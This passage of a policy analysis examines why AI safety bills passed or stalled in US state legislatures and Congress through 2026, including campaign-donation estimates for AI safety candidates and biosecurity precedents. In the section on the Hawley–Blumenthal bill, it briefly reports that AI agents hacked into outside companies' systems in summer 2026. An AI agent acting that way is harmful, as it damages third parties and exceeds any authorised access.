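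Perez had also been feuding with DeSantis since becoming speaker in 2025. On the day he dismissed the AI bill, he refused to take up the governor's bill on vaccine exemptions, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). Trump's order did not address vaccines, so a quarrel over power is a plausible part of the explanation for the two refusals. They do not prove that the feud decided either issue, since Perez said he was uncomfortable with the vaccine bill itself.

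This is one of the clearest recent examples of negative agenda control, though it fits cartel theory imperfectly. According to that theory, leaders protect the majority party from bills that most of its members oppose. Republican senators supported this bill almost unanimously, and House Republicans never had to take a position. Perez may have been protecting them from a bill they disliked, from a vote against either the governor or the president, or only from DeSantis.

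A change of speaker offers a partial test. In April, Sam Garrison, the Republican due to succeed Perez, agreed with him that the federal government should take the lead. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that in November, as the new speaker, Garrison urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. If the House passes a similar bill in 2027, the same party will have blocked it under one speaker and passed it under another. The test is only partial because DeSantis leaves office in January, which will also end the feud.

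### Giovanni Capriglione's reduced bill in Texas

Republicans also controlled Texas when Representative Giovanni Capriglione got HB 149 through the legislature in 2025. The proposal was originally much broader. Langehennig described the version under discussion that January as one of the most comprehensive AI bills in the country. It built on Colorado's law and mainly required companies to document their activities if they distributed AI systems or used them to serve the public.

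MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* called the Texas bill that reached Governor Greg Abbott the "pared-back version". Bloomberg Government lists the bill's main provisions as a requirement that state agencies tell people when they are dealing with AI on government websites, a ban on collecting biometric identifiers without consent, and restrictions on AI-made sexual material involving children. None of these resembles the earlier documentation duty.

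Capriglione presented the narrower approach as a matter of principle, telling Bloomberg Government that legislators disagree over whether to regulate what AI "could theoretically do" or things "that we absolutely do not want" it to do, and that Texas had found the second more effective. AI safety bills mostly concern harms that have not happened yet, so this principle would rule out much of their content. HB 149 is evidence that a capable sponsor can pass an AI law under a Republican majority, but weak evidence that the same sponsor could pass a frontier law.

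The bill was narrowed months before Trump's executive order, so the order cannot explain the change. Texas Republicans may have wanted a narrower law anyway, or Capriglione may have cut the bill because he expected leaders to object. When a sponsor gives way before leaders object, there is no record of the leaders' influence. As with the RAISE Act, the bill would count as a full success for the sponsor in a simple tally of laws.

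### Resistance inside Democratic majorities

Democratic governors also veto or demand changes to AI bills passed by Democratic legislatures. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's Kathy Hochul insisted on rewriting the RAISE Act. MultiState reports that Colorado's Jared Polis vetoed HB 1004, a ban on using algorithms to set rents, in 2025. He agreed with its aim but feared that it would also outlaw legitimate software that benefited tenants and landlords.

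Connecticut, another Democratic trifecta, moved slowly even on a subject that rarely divides the parties. According to MultiState, in mid-2025 it was one of the few states without a law against sexual deepfakes, although members had introduced many bills. A House proposal then tried to get the ban through by putting it in the state budget, which had to pass. On frontier AI, the legislature went only as far as the pilot programme in HB 5222 in May 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says that outside experts in the programme check AI systems against risk standards that the state sets.

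Opposition to contested AI bills came at different stages in the two parties. In California, New York and Colorado, both chambers passed the bill before a governor objected. The governors gave reasons, which helped sponsors in California and New York write an acceptable version. In Utah and Florida, House leaders set the bill aside earlier, and Fiefia reportedly heard that no change would be enough. A sponsor's skill at compromise helps little when the opponent does not want an agreement. White House officials would sometimes bargain, as in Tennessee and Nebraska, but they wanted the frontier rules removed altogether.

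Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads an advocacy group for AI regulation, told Bloomberg Government that the people at political "choke points" were being intimidated. His group has an interest in promoting that account, and some leaders may agree with the White House. Either way, the size of the majority was not the obstacle in these cases, so another Republican in the Utah or Florida House would have changed nothing unless that member could influence the leaders.

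### How partisan AI had become by late 2026

Enacted laws on frontier AI safety had split along party lines. Only Democratic trifectas had passed laws imposing comprehensive duties on frontier developers, while Republican legislatures had set aside such bills or removed the relevant provisions. Bloomberg Government sees a wider pattern in which Democratic states regulate high-risk systems and automated decisions in general, and Republican states focus on particular abuses.

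The votes were much less divided. Florida's senators voted 37–1 for their bill, Utah's representatives voted 68–1 for the chatbot bill, and Illinois's representatives voted unanimously for a frontier law. But the first two bills were mainly about chatbots and consumer protection, so those votes are weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on duties for frontier developers. The Illinois vote and the 8–0 committee vote in Utah are better evidence. Both suggest that many Republicans will support such duties when a bill comes to a vote, although Illinois Republicans were in the minority and could not have stopped theirs.

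Republican voters were also less hostile to regulation than the outcomes imply. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by WTOP, roughly 9 in 10 Democrats and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Answers to a general question may not predict support for a particular bill, especially after the president has opposed it.

Legislators continued to organise across party lines. In June, 203 of them from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress was considering.

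Roll calls show that votes on AI bills became more partisan from 2019 to 2022. By 2026, the sharper conflict in Republican states was between legislators who wanted AI rules and the leaders or White House officials who did not. Party control still helped predict which frontier bills passed, partly because Republican leaders had reasons to defer to a Republican president. A new president, or a change in Trump's position, could make party control a weaker predictor even if no legislative chamber changed hands.

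## AI bills in Congress and the case for electing a champion

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law imposing safety duties on frontier developers. The table compares the main AI safety bills of 2025 and 2026 with three measures on related subjects: a bill on children's safety online, a law against sexual deepfakes and a proposed ban on state AI laws.

| Measure | Main backers | Control of Congress | Result |
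|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Blumenthal (D), Blackburn (R) | Democratic Senate, Republican House | Senate passes it 91–3, no House vote |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2024 | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Democratic Senate, Republican House | Senate passes it without objection, no House vote |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Cruz, Klobuchar, White House | Republican in both chambers | Becomes law |
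| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Cruz, House Republican leaders | Republican in both chambers | Senate removes it 99–1 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025–26 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Republican in both chambers | No reported floor vote by December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Republican in both chambers | Trahan rewriting it for the next Congress |

### A 91–3 vote and no law

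Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate in 2022. It would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The sponsors rewrote it several times to answer objections, and on 30 July 2024 the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3.

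Although the bill had two committed sponsors and near-unanimous support in the Senate, Republican leaders in the House never put it to a vote. A House committee approved a modified version in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson had concerns about its effect on free speech, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

One party did not simply kill the other's bill. Blackburn belonged to the speaker's party, and only two Republican senators voted no. If the House had voted in the same proportion as the Senate, the bill would have passed by about 420 to 14. But House Republicans may have liked the bill less than Senate Republicans did, and senators could vote for children's safety knowing that the House might stop the bill anyway.

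The disagreement was easier to see in December 2025, when a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the narrower bills had support from both parties, but that the parties disagreed about how the Kids Online Safety Act should be enforced and whether it should override state laws. The leaders who withheld a vote in 2024 may therefore have spared their members a real dispute.

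### The same deepfake bill in two Congresses

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in 2024. The Senate passed it without objection that December, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

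Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it without objection in February, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

The bill had the same sponsors in 2024 and 2025, so their skill and commitment cannot explain the different outcomes. Party control of the House cannot explain them either, because Republicans held it in both years. Republicans took the Senate in between, but the Senate had already passed the bill under the Democrats. The obstacle in 2024 was the House calendar, because the bill arrived with only a few weeks left in the session. In 2025 it arrived early, and Melania Trump campaigned for it in March.

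Her support probably mattered, because it gave House leaders a reason to spend floor time on the bill and removed any fear of a veto. But the early start might have been enough by itself, since only two House members voted no. The bill also required much less of platforms than the Kids Online Safety Act would have, and large companies such as Meta endorsed it. Cruz and Klobuchar deserve credit for choosing a narrow text that almost nobody opposed and having it ready when the White House took an interest.

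### Must-pass bills

A sponsor who cannot get floor time for an AI bill can try to attach its text to a must-pass bill, most often the defence authorization, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Members can add text when the armed services committees draft the bill, when either chamber amends it on the floor, or when negotiators from both chambers write the final version. Members then vote yes or no on the whole package, so a senator who mildly dislikes an AI provision will seldom vote against military pay to stop it.

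Adding a provision to the annual defense authorization bill avoids the wait for separate floor time, but party leaders can still block it. The House Rules Committee chooses which amendments members can offer. Senior members of the armed services committees run the final negotiations, and they tend to drop a provision if party leaders or the committee that normally handles the subject objects. A sponsor with a seat on an armed services committee may therefore do better than one with a long list of cosponsors. Sponsors of biosecurity measures also use the defense bill.

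The 2026 defence law included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues. Because these provisions cover the government's own conduct, they fit a defence bill more easily than duties on private developers would.

A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia strengthened a push by members of both parties to add limits on AI chip exports to the bill for 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The sponsors had already written their chip bills, but they depended on both leaders to get them into it.

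### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI through a different must-pass bill, the budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation protects tax and spending bills from a filibuster, so the Senate can pass them by a simple majority. House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in their bill, which passed 215–214 in May. House members could not vote on the moratorium separately.

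Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money because provisions of a reconciliation bill have to affect the budget. Blackburn objected that it would block state protections for children and musicians before Congress had passed federal ones. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, abandoned it a day later, and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on 1 July.

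The procedure helped them because senators can offer as many amendments as they like to a reconciliation bill, and leaders cannot keep those amendments from a vote. By choosing reconciliation to avoid the filibuster, the leaders gave up their usual power to protect a provision from floor amendments.

Opposition to the moratorium was much weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that he would lose. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so the amendment to remove it needed only four Republican votes to pass. Blackburn's break with Cruz was decisive, because an agreement between them might have kept enough Republicans together to defeat the amendment.

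The moratorium might have failed even without Blackburn. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and many Republican governors also opposed it, so Cantwell might have found four votes elsewhere. Removing a provision is also far easier than enacting one. Blackburn and Cantwell had to win a single vote that leaders could not block, while the sponsor of a new law has to win at every stage.

### Later attempts at federal preemption

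Preemption means a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. By March 2026, Republican leaders had twice failed to pass it by attaching it to unrelated bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. They then hoped to add it to a package of children's online safety bills that Democrats might support. The White House also published a national AI framework that month. It was four pages of recommendations and did not itself override any state law, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

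Two House members proposed a bargain instead. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but leave them free to regulate how people use them. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish a safety plan, report on the risks of each new model before releasing it, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

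The draft used the same threshold for catastrophic risk as Illinois's SB 315 but required audits twice as often. A legislator who wanted strict rules could reasonably have supported it even though it would have frozen some state laws. The main federal duties and the broadest limits on the states would both expire after three years. If Congress did not renew them, developers would again face only state laws.

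The same month, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which he wrote with Trahan. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. The bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

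The November elections changed the negotiations over the bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She was also adding audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Aldrich and Rohde's theory of conditional party government predicts this. The Democratic author had the same interest in AI as before, but once her party was about to control the House, she could move the text towards what its members wanted. A stronger bill without a Republican author may still be less likely to become law, because the Senate and the president also have to accept it.

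### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill after the summer's incidents

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. It would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, and developers could not release a system unless they took part. The bill made little progress for a year.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked into outside companies' systems, and in September several current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly warned about the technology. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. The two senators argued that the hacks had removed any remaining doubt about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

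In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was open and the policy entrepreneurs had a solution ready. But Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was more willing, and was negotiating a different safety bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Courts might decide whether the government could block a model's release. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

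The Senate talks included the majority leader, the chair of the relevant committee and a senior member of the other party, and few bills have better-placed backers. The talks had still stalled by 29 September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Agenda control in the Senate cannot explain this, because the majority leader, who held it, was one of the negotiators. The negotiators may have disagreed about preemption or about the government's powers. Trump had also suggested that he would not sign new rules, which gave Republicans less reason to make difficult concessions.

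In early October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Under the bill, developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Hawley differed from many Republican colleagues, who worried more about competition with China, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

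Neither of Hawley's bills was reported to have reached the floor by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law should include or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

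### New majorities under the same president

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They will control the committees and the calendar from January, but they will not have the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster or the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

| To pass a bill | House Republicans needed | Senate Republicans needed |
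|---|---|---|
| By simple majority | 0 | 0 |
| Over a filibuster | not applicable | 4 |
| Over a veto | 31 | 11 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. They suggest that a few Republican champions could matter more in the next Congress than several additional Democrats. Each additional Democratic seat reduces the number of Republicans needed by one, but a Republican who brings ten colleagues along changes whether a bill can survive a veto.

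Democrats have not settled who will handle AI bills. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked his party's leaders to create a select committee on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu of California privately proposed one in the House. An AI champion who chaired such a committee could control its hearings. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite reports that incoming committee leaders in the House were lobbying against the idea to protect their authority.

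Senate Democrats controlled the chamber in 2023 and formed a working group on AI, but their majority did not produce an AI safety law. Three years later, Hickenlooper complained, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* also reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was working with future committee heads on an AI agenda for January. Cruz, who will lose his chair, hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

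### Neyman's argument for Bores and Wiener

Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations, has made the most detailed public case for backing individual champions. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), he urged readers to donate to the New York legislator's campaign for Congress on the day it began. He estimated that Bores had a 20% chance of winning, and that each additional $85,000 given that day would raise that chance by one percentage point.

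Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%. He assumed that $300 of advertising would win one vote, so $300,000 would win 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of victory by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point. He divided this by 2.5 because a strong first day of fundraising attracts endorsements and discourages rivals, then added about a tenth in case the donations provoked more spending against Bores. He thought it about as likely as not that the true cost per point lay between $40,000 and $170,000.

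The value of a Bores victory was harder to estimate. Neyman thought a member of Congress who put AI safety first could add funding for it to large spending bills, improve the safety provisions in other AI bills, and have a major bill ready when the politics allowed. He also gave Bores a 4% chance of later becoming a senator and a 4% chance of a cabinet-level post.

Neyman combined these effects into an estimate of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. He believed that wise rather than unwise federal decisions on AI would lower it by five percentage points, that Congress accounted for 10% of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result to include Bores's possible later jobs:

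5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

Neyman's 2% figure has the least evidence behind it. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of influence would be about 0.19%, less than a tenth of Neyman's 2%. A specialist whose colleagues have little interest in the subject could plausibly have that much influence, but a new member has no seniority and chairs no committee. If the figure were 0.2%, the overall estimate would fall to 1 in 50,000.

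Neyman's account of the RAISE Act also shows why a champion's record may not transfer fully to Congress. In New York, the speaker and the Senate majority leader decide which bills get a vote, and Neyman wrote that they took a political risk by allowing this one. Bores had built goodwill with them by being an effective legislator and used much of it on the bill, and he would have had to earn goodwill again in Congress.

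Two days later Scott Wiener entered the race for a San Francisco House seat, and Neyman published *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025). He rated a donation to Wiener 75% as good as one to Bores, mainly because Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, still held the seat. He thought Pelosi was 60% likely to retire, and gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she did and 10% if she did not, or about 30% overall. Pelosi announced her retirement two weeks later.

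Neyman called Wiener probably the most effective state legislator in the country. He based this on his own impression, the agreement of a couple of policy experts and an answer from ChatGPT about California, which together are much weaker evidence than an effectiveness score. He was less sure that Wiener would make AI safety his first priority, since Wiener had worked at least as hard on housing. He expected Wiener to give AI safety higher priority if voters came to care more about AI.

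One reader pointed out that the estimate in Neyman's April 2026 post, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, was lower than the October figure, which implied that a $3,500 donation would add about 0.04 points to Bores's chance of winning. Neyman answered that he had meant only that a close result had become more likely. *Epistemic spot check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised him for publishing a model and argued that more people should check such estimates.

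Neyman had also warned that donating publicly to a Democrat could keep people from later getting a federal job. A reader of the forum's copy of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* agreed with the reasons for donating but thought the warning was overstated, because politicians often forgive past critics.

### The argument for majorities

A donor could instead support the party more likely to advance AI safety bills, focusing on races that might decide which party controls a chamber. The majority's control of the agenda affects every AI safety bill, including those of champions already in Congress. The Kids Online Safety Act had two determined sponsors but still needed the House speaker to bring it to a vote. A different speaker might have done so, but another champion in the House would probably not have changed the speaker's decision.

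Champions also became less scarce. In October 2025 Neyman thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to prioritise AI safety. A year later, members from both parties had written bills on testing, audits, liability and shutdown switches, and more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Joining a caucus takes little effort, so most of those members may not be champions, but AI safety bills no longer lack sponsors.

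The argument for majorities also has weaknesses. The donor must know which party's majority would help, and the parties' positions on AI may change. House Republican leaders backed the moratorium, but Republicans also helped remove it. A majority also passes few laws that the president opposes. Money is often less useful in a decisive race, because both parties already spend heavily there.

### The 2026 campaigns

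The super PAC Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which favours more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

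Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts AI groups' total spending on the race at over $27 million. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and groups in favour of AI safety spent well over twice as much to support him. The governor and the retiring incumbent endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave at least $10 million to support him.

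Bores's loss is consistent with Neyman's estimate, since a candidate with a 20% chance loses four times out of five. But the price of a vote appears to have risen sharply. If turnout matched the 90,000 that Neyman expected, Bores lost by about 3,600 votes, which would cost $1.1 million at $300 each. Super PACs supporting him spent more than $16 million. Much of that probably only offset opposing spending, and Neyman had warned that super PAC money helps less than early donations to a campaign.

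Lasher's win may not have been a setback for AI regulation. In his victory speech, he said he would not take cues from either AI company that had spent money on the race. The value of electing Bores was the difference between what he and Lasher would have done in office, which was smaller than the difference between Bores and an opponent of regulation.

Wiener won, and Chan conceded. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported that he led 55% to 44% with a little over half the vote counted. Pelosi, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, had endorsed Chan. Wiener's campaign document, *Scott Wiener’s Tech Platform* (2026), proposed a federal AI safety regulator and disclosure rules that go further than California's SB 53. In his victory statement, he listed AI regulation after health care, clean energy and public transport. This fits Neyman's doubt about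 his priorities, but the order of a list is weak evidence.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes the general election as a defeat for the technology industry's largest donors. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Sherrod Brown of Ohio won back a Senate seat after the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $40 million to defeat him in 2024.

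Democrats did well almost everywhere, so these results do not show that backing AI companies lost anyone the election. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that figure combines worries about electricity bills with worries about AI safety. The two AI super PAC networks had also mostly stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. Their money had gone mainly into primaries, where it could affect a party's choice of candidate but not which party won the seat.

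### What one seat is worth

Suppose a party's majority raises an AI safety bill's chance of becoming law by 10 percentage points, and a seat decides the majority once in 50 elections. Winning the seat for that party then raises the bill's chance by an average of 0.2 points (10 ÷ 50). Electing a champion helps the bill more than that only if the champion raises its chance by over 0.2 points compared with whoever would otherwise hold the seat.

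One in 50 is close to the historical record for the House. In the 49 elections from 1930 to 2026, only the first gave the winning party exactly the 218 seats it needed for a majority. The rate is higher in the Senate, where the winning party would have lost control with one seat fewer in three of the 14 elections from 2000 to 2026 (2000, 2006 and 2020), or about one in five. The table shows how much a seat's party is worth, in percentage points, under different assumptions.

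| Chance that the seat decides the majority | Majority adds 2 points | Majority adds 10 points | Majority adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (a lopsided year) | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 50 (a typical House seat) | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 5 (a Senate seat) | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |

In the House, a champion who has even a small effect on a bill's chance of becoming law can matter more than which party holds the seat. Raising that chance to 12% is enough if the alternative member would have raised it to 11.5%, but not if the alternative would have raised it to 11.9%. In a closely divided Senate, the champion would have to add about 2 percentage points, which few members could do without a committee chair or votes from the other party.

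The left-hand column may describe 2027 and 2028 best, because a Democratic Congress faces a president who has repeatedly rejected AI regulation. Under a more sympathetic president, a column further to the right would fit better. In hindsight, the 2026 results put the House in the top row, since Democrats would have had to lose 42 more seats to miss a majority. Donors could not know that in October 2025, so they had to use the odds at the time.

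Bores and Wiener ran in safe Democratic districts, and their main rivals were also Democrats, so the choice between candidates could not affect which party held the majority. For a donor considering either race, the majority matters only because the same money could go to a competitive race elsewhere.

That comparison depends on prices. Suppose that $500,000 raises a party's chance of winning a competitive House race by one point. A donor with $1 million could then raise it by two points, which would add 0.004 points to the bill's chance if winning the seat adds 0.2. At Neyman's launch-day price of $85,000 per point, the same money raises the champion's chance of winning by almost 12 points, so the champion is the better choice if he or she would add more than about 0.03 points to the bill's chance once in office. If rival super PACs have pushed the price to $1 million per point, the champion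 has to add more than 0.4 points.

The calculation covers one bill in one Congress. A majority is worth more when counted across several AI bills, and more still to a donor who cares about other issues it could help. Counting future Congresses favors a champion in a safe seat, who can serve for decades and try again after a bill fails, as Wiener did in California, while a majority may last only two years. Either adjustment could easily be larger than the gap between 0.2 and a champion's likely effect.

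Some races can both flip a seat to the other party and elect a champion of AI legislation. Manny Rutinel, who had promoted AI regulation in Colorado's legislature and made it central to his campaign, won a House district that Republicans had narrowly taken in 2024. If a Democratic win there was worth 0.2 points and Rutinel's own work would add 0.3 compared with another Democrat's, electing him was worth 0.5 points.

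## Biosecurity and other long-horizon bills in Congress

Congress has legislated on pandemics, biological weapons and unsecured nuclear material for more than three decades, long enough to see what happened to some of the laws after their sponsors left Congress. These subjects resemble AI safety because the possible harm is severe but may be years away, so members gain few votes by working on them. These subjects also divide the parties less than most issues do.

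| Bill | Main sponsors and their positions | Control of Congress | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to the Soviet Union, first attempt, 1991 | Aspin (D) and Nunn (D), chairs of the two armed services committees | Democratic | Annual defence bill | Dropped in final negotiations |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | Nunn, as above; Lugar (R), senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee | Democratic | Bill on a European arms treaty | Law |
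| Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, 2006 | Burr (R), subcommittee chair | Republican | Own bill | Law |
| First renewal, 2013 | Rogers (R), chair of House Intelligence; Burr, minority senator | Republican House, Democratic Senate | Own bill | Law, 17 months late |
| Second renewal, 2019 | Burr, chair of Senate Intelligence; Casey (D), minority senator | Democratic House, Republican Senate | Own bill | Law, 9 months late |
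| Third renewal, 2023–24 | Casey, majority senator; Hudson (R), majority House member | Republican House, Democratic Senate | Own bills, then a spending bill | No law |
| Third renewal, 2026 | Trahan (D) and Dunn (R), House members | Republican | Own bill | Introduced in November |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Portman (R) and Peters (D), senior Republican and chair of Senate Homeland Security | Democratic | Annual defence bill | Law |
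| Securing Gene Synthesis Act, 2023 | Markey (D), majority senator; Eshoo (D), minority House member | Republican House, Democratic Senate | Own bills | No vote |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, 2026 | Cotton (R) and Klobuchar (D), each third in their party's Senate leadership | Republican | Own bill | No reported law by December |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, 2025–26 | Salinas (D), minority House member | Republican | Own bill | Passed the House |

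The five successes came under Republican, Democratic and divided Congresses, and under presidents of both parties. This fits the theory that party control matters less where the parties want similar policies. But bills on the same subjects also failed under Republican and divided Congresses, so broad agreement was not enough to pass a law.

### Nunn and Lugar in 1991

In August 1991 hard-line communists tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, began to break up. Les Aspin and Sam Nunn, who chaired the House and Senate armed services committees, wanted to let the president spend up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They added the proposal during the final negotiations on the annual defence bill, so neither chamber had debated it.

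Few sponsors could have been better placed than Aspin and Nunn, but their plan failed. Opponents described it as foreign aid during a recession, and President George H. W. Bush's administration gave it little support. On 5 November Harris Wofford won a Senate race in Pennsylvania after telling voters that Washington should attend to problems at home. Aspin and Nunn withdrew the plan about a week later.

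Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. They invited other senators to hear Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist whose team had just studied how Soviet weapons might be stolen, sold or fired without authority. Their new proposal was to spend $500 million, mainly on destroying and securing weapons. On 25 November the Senate adopted it by 86 votes to 8 as an amendment to a bill on a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Bush signed the final version in December, with up to $400 million for the weapons programme.

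The two attempts were less than two weeks apart and had the same majority, president and principal sponsor. The purpose, price, vehicle and Republican partner all changed, so it is impossible to say how much each one mattered. But Nunn and Lugar made all four changes. This is stronger evidence of individual influence than exists for most champions, because few bills fail and then pass within the same month.

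Nunn's position as committee chair also mattered. His committee oversaw the defence budget, which funded the programme, and he could protect the programme in later defence bills. A senator with the same commitment who was not a chair would have found it harder to secure the money or protect the programme.

Without Senators Nunn and Lugar, Congress might still have acted in 1992, when it passed a broader law on aid to the former Soviet states that included money for disarmament. The two may therefore have brought the funding forward by about a year. The Pentagon spent the first money slowly, so the earlier start mattered less, but early work with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan probably made later agreements easier.

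The last three of those countries had given up the nuclear weapons on their soil by the end of 1996. Over two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. Nunn and Lugar can't take all the credit, since Ukraine's decision also depended on security assurances, compensation and pressure from Washington and Moscow.

The programme also survived a change of majority. Republicans won both chambers in 1994, and some saw the programme as a subsidy to Russia's armed forces. Congress cut its annual funding from $400 million to $300 million but did not end it. Nunn retired in January 1997, and Lugar lost a primary in 2012. By then the Pentagon had an office running it, and Congress renewed its budget through the annual defence bill. Russia, rather than Congress, ended most of the work on Russian soil in 2013 and 2014.

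### Richard Burr and pandemic preparedness

Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, entered the Senate in 2005 and became chair of a health subcommittee on bioterrorism and public health. That October he proposed a bill to create an agency that would fund the development of vaccines and drugs that companies had little commercial reason to make. Critics objected to the bill's legal protection for manufacturers and its exemption of the agency from freedom-of-information law, and the bill stalled.

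Congress passed the legal protection separately in December 2005. Burr narrowed the secrecy clause and returned in 2006 with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). The Senate's senior health Democrat, Edward Kennedy, supported it, and Mike Rogers and Anna Eshoo led the work in the House. Congress passed the bill that December, a month after Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers in the election.

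The act put one senior health official in charge of preparing for emergencies. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helped pay for Covid-19 vaccines 14 years later.

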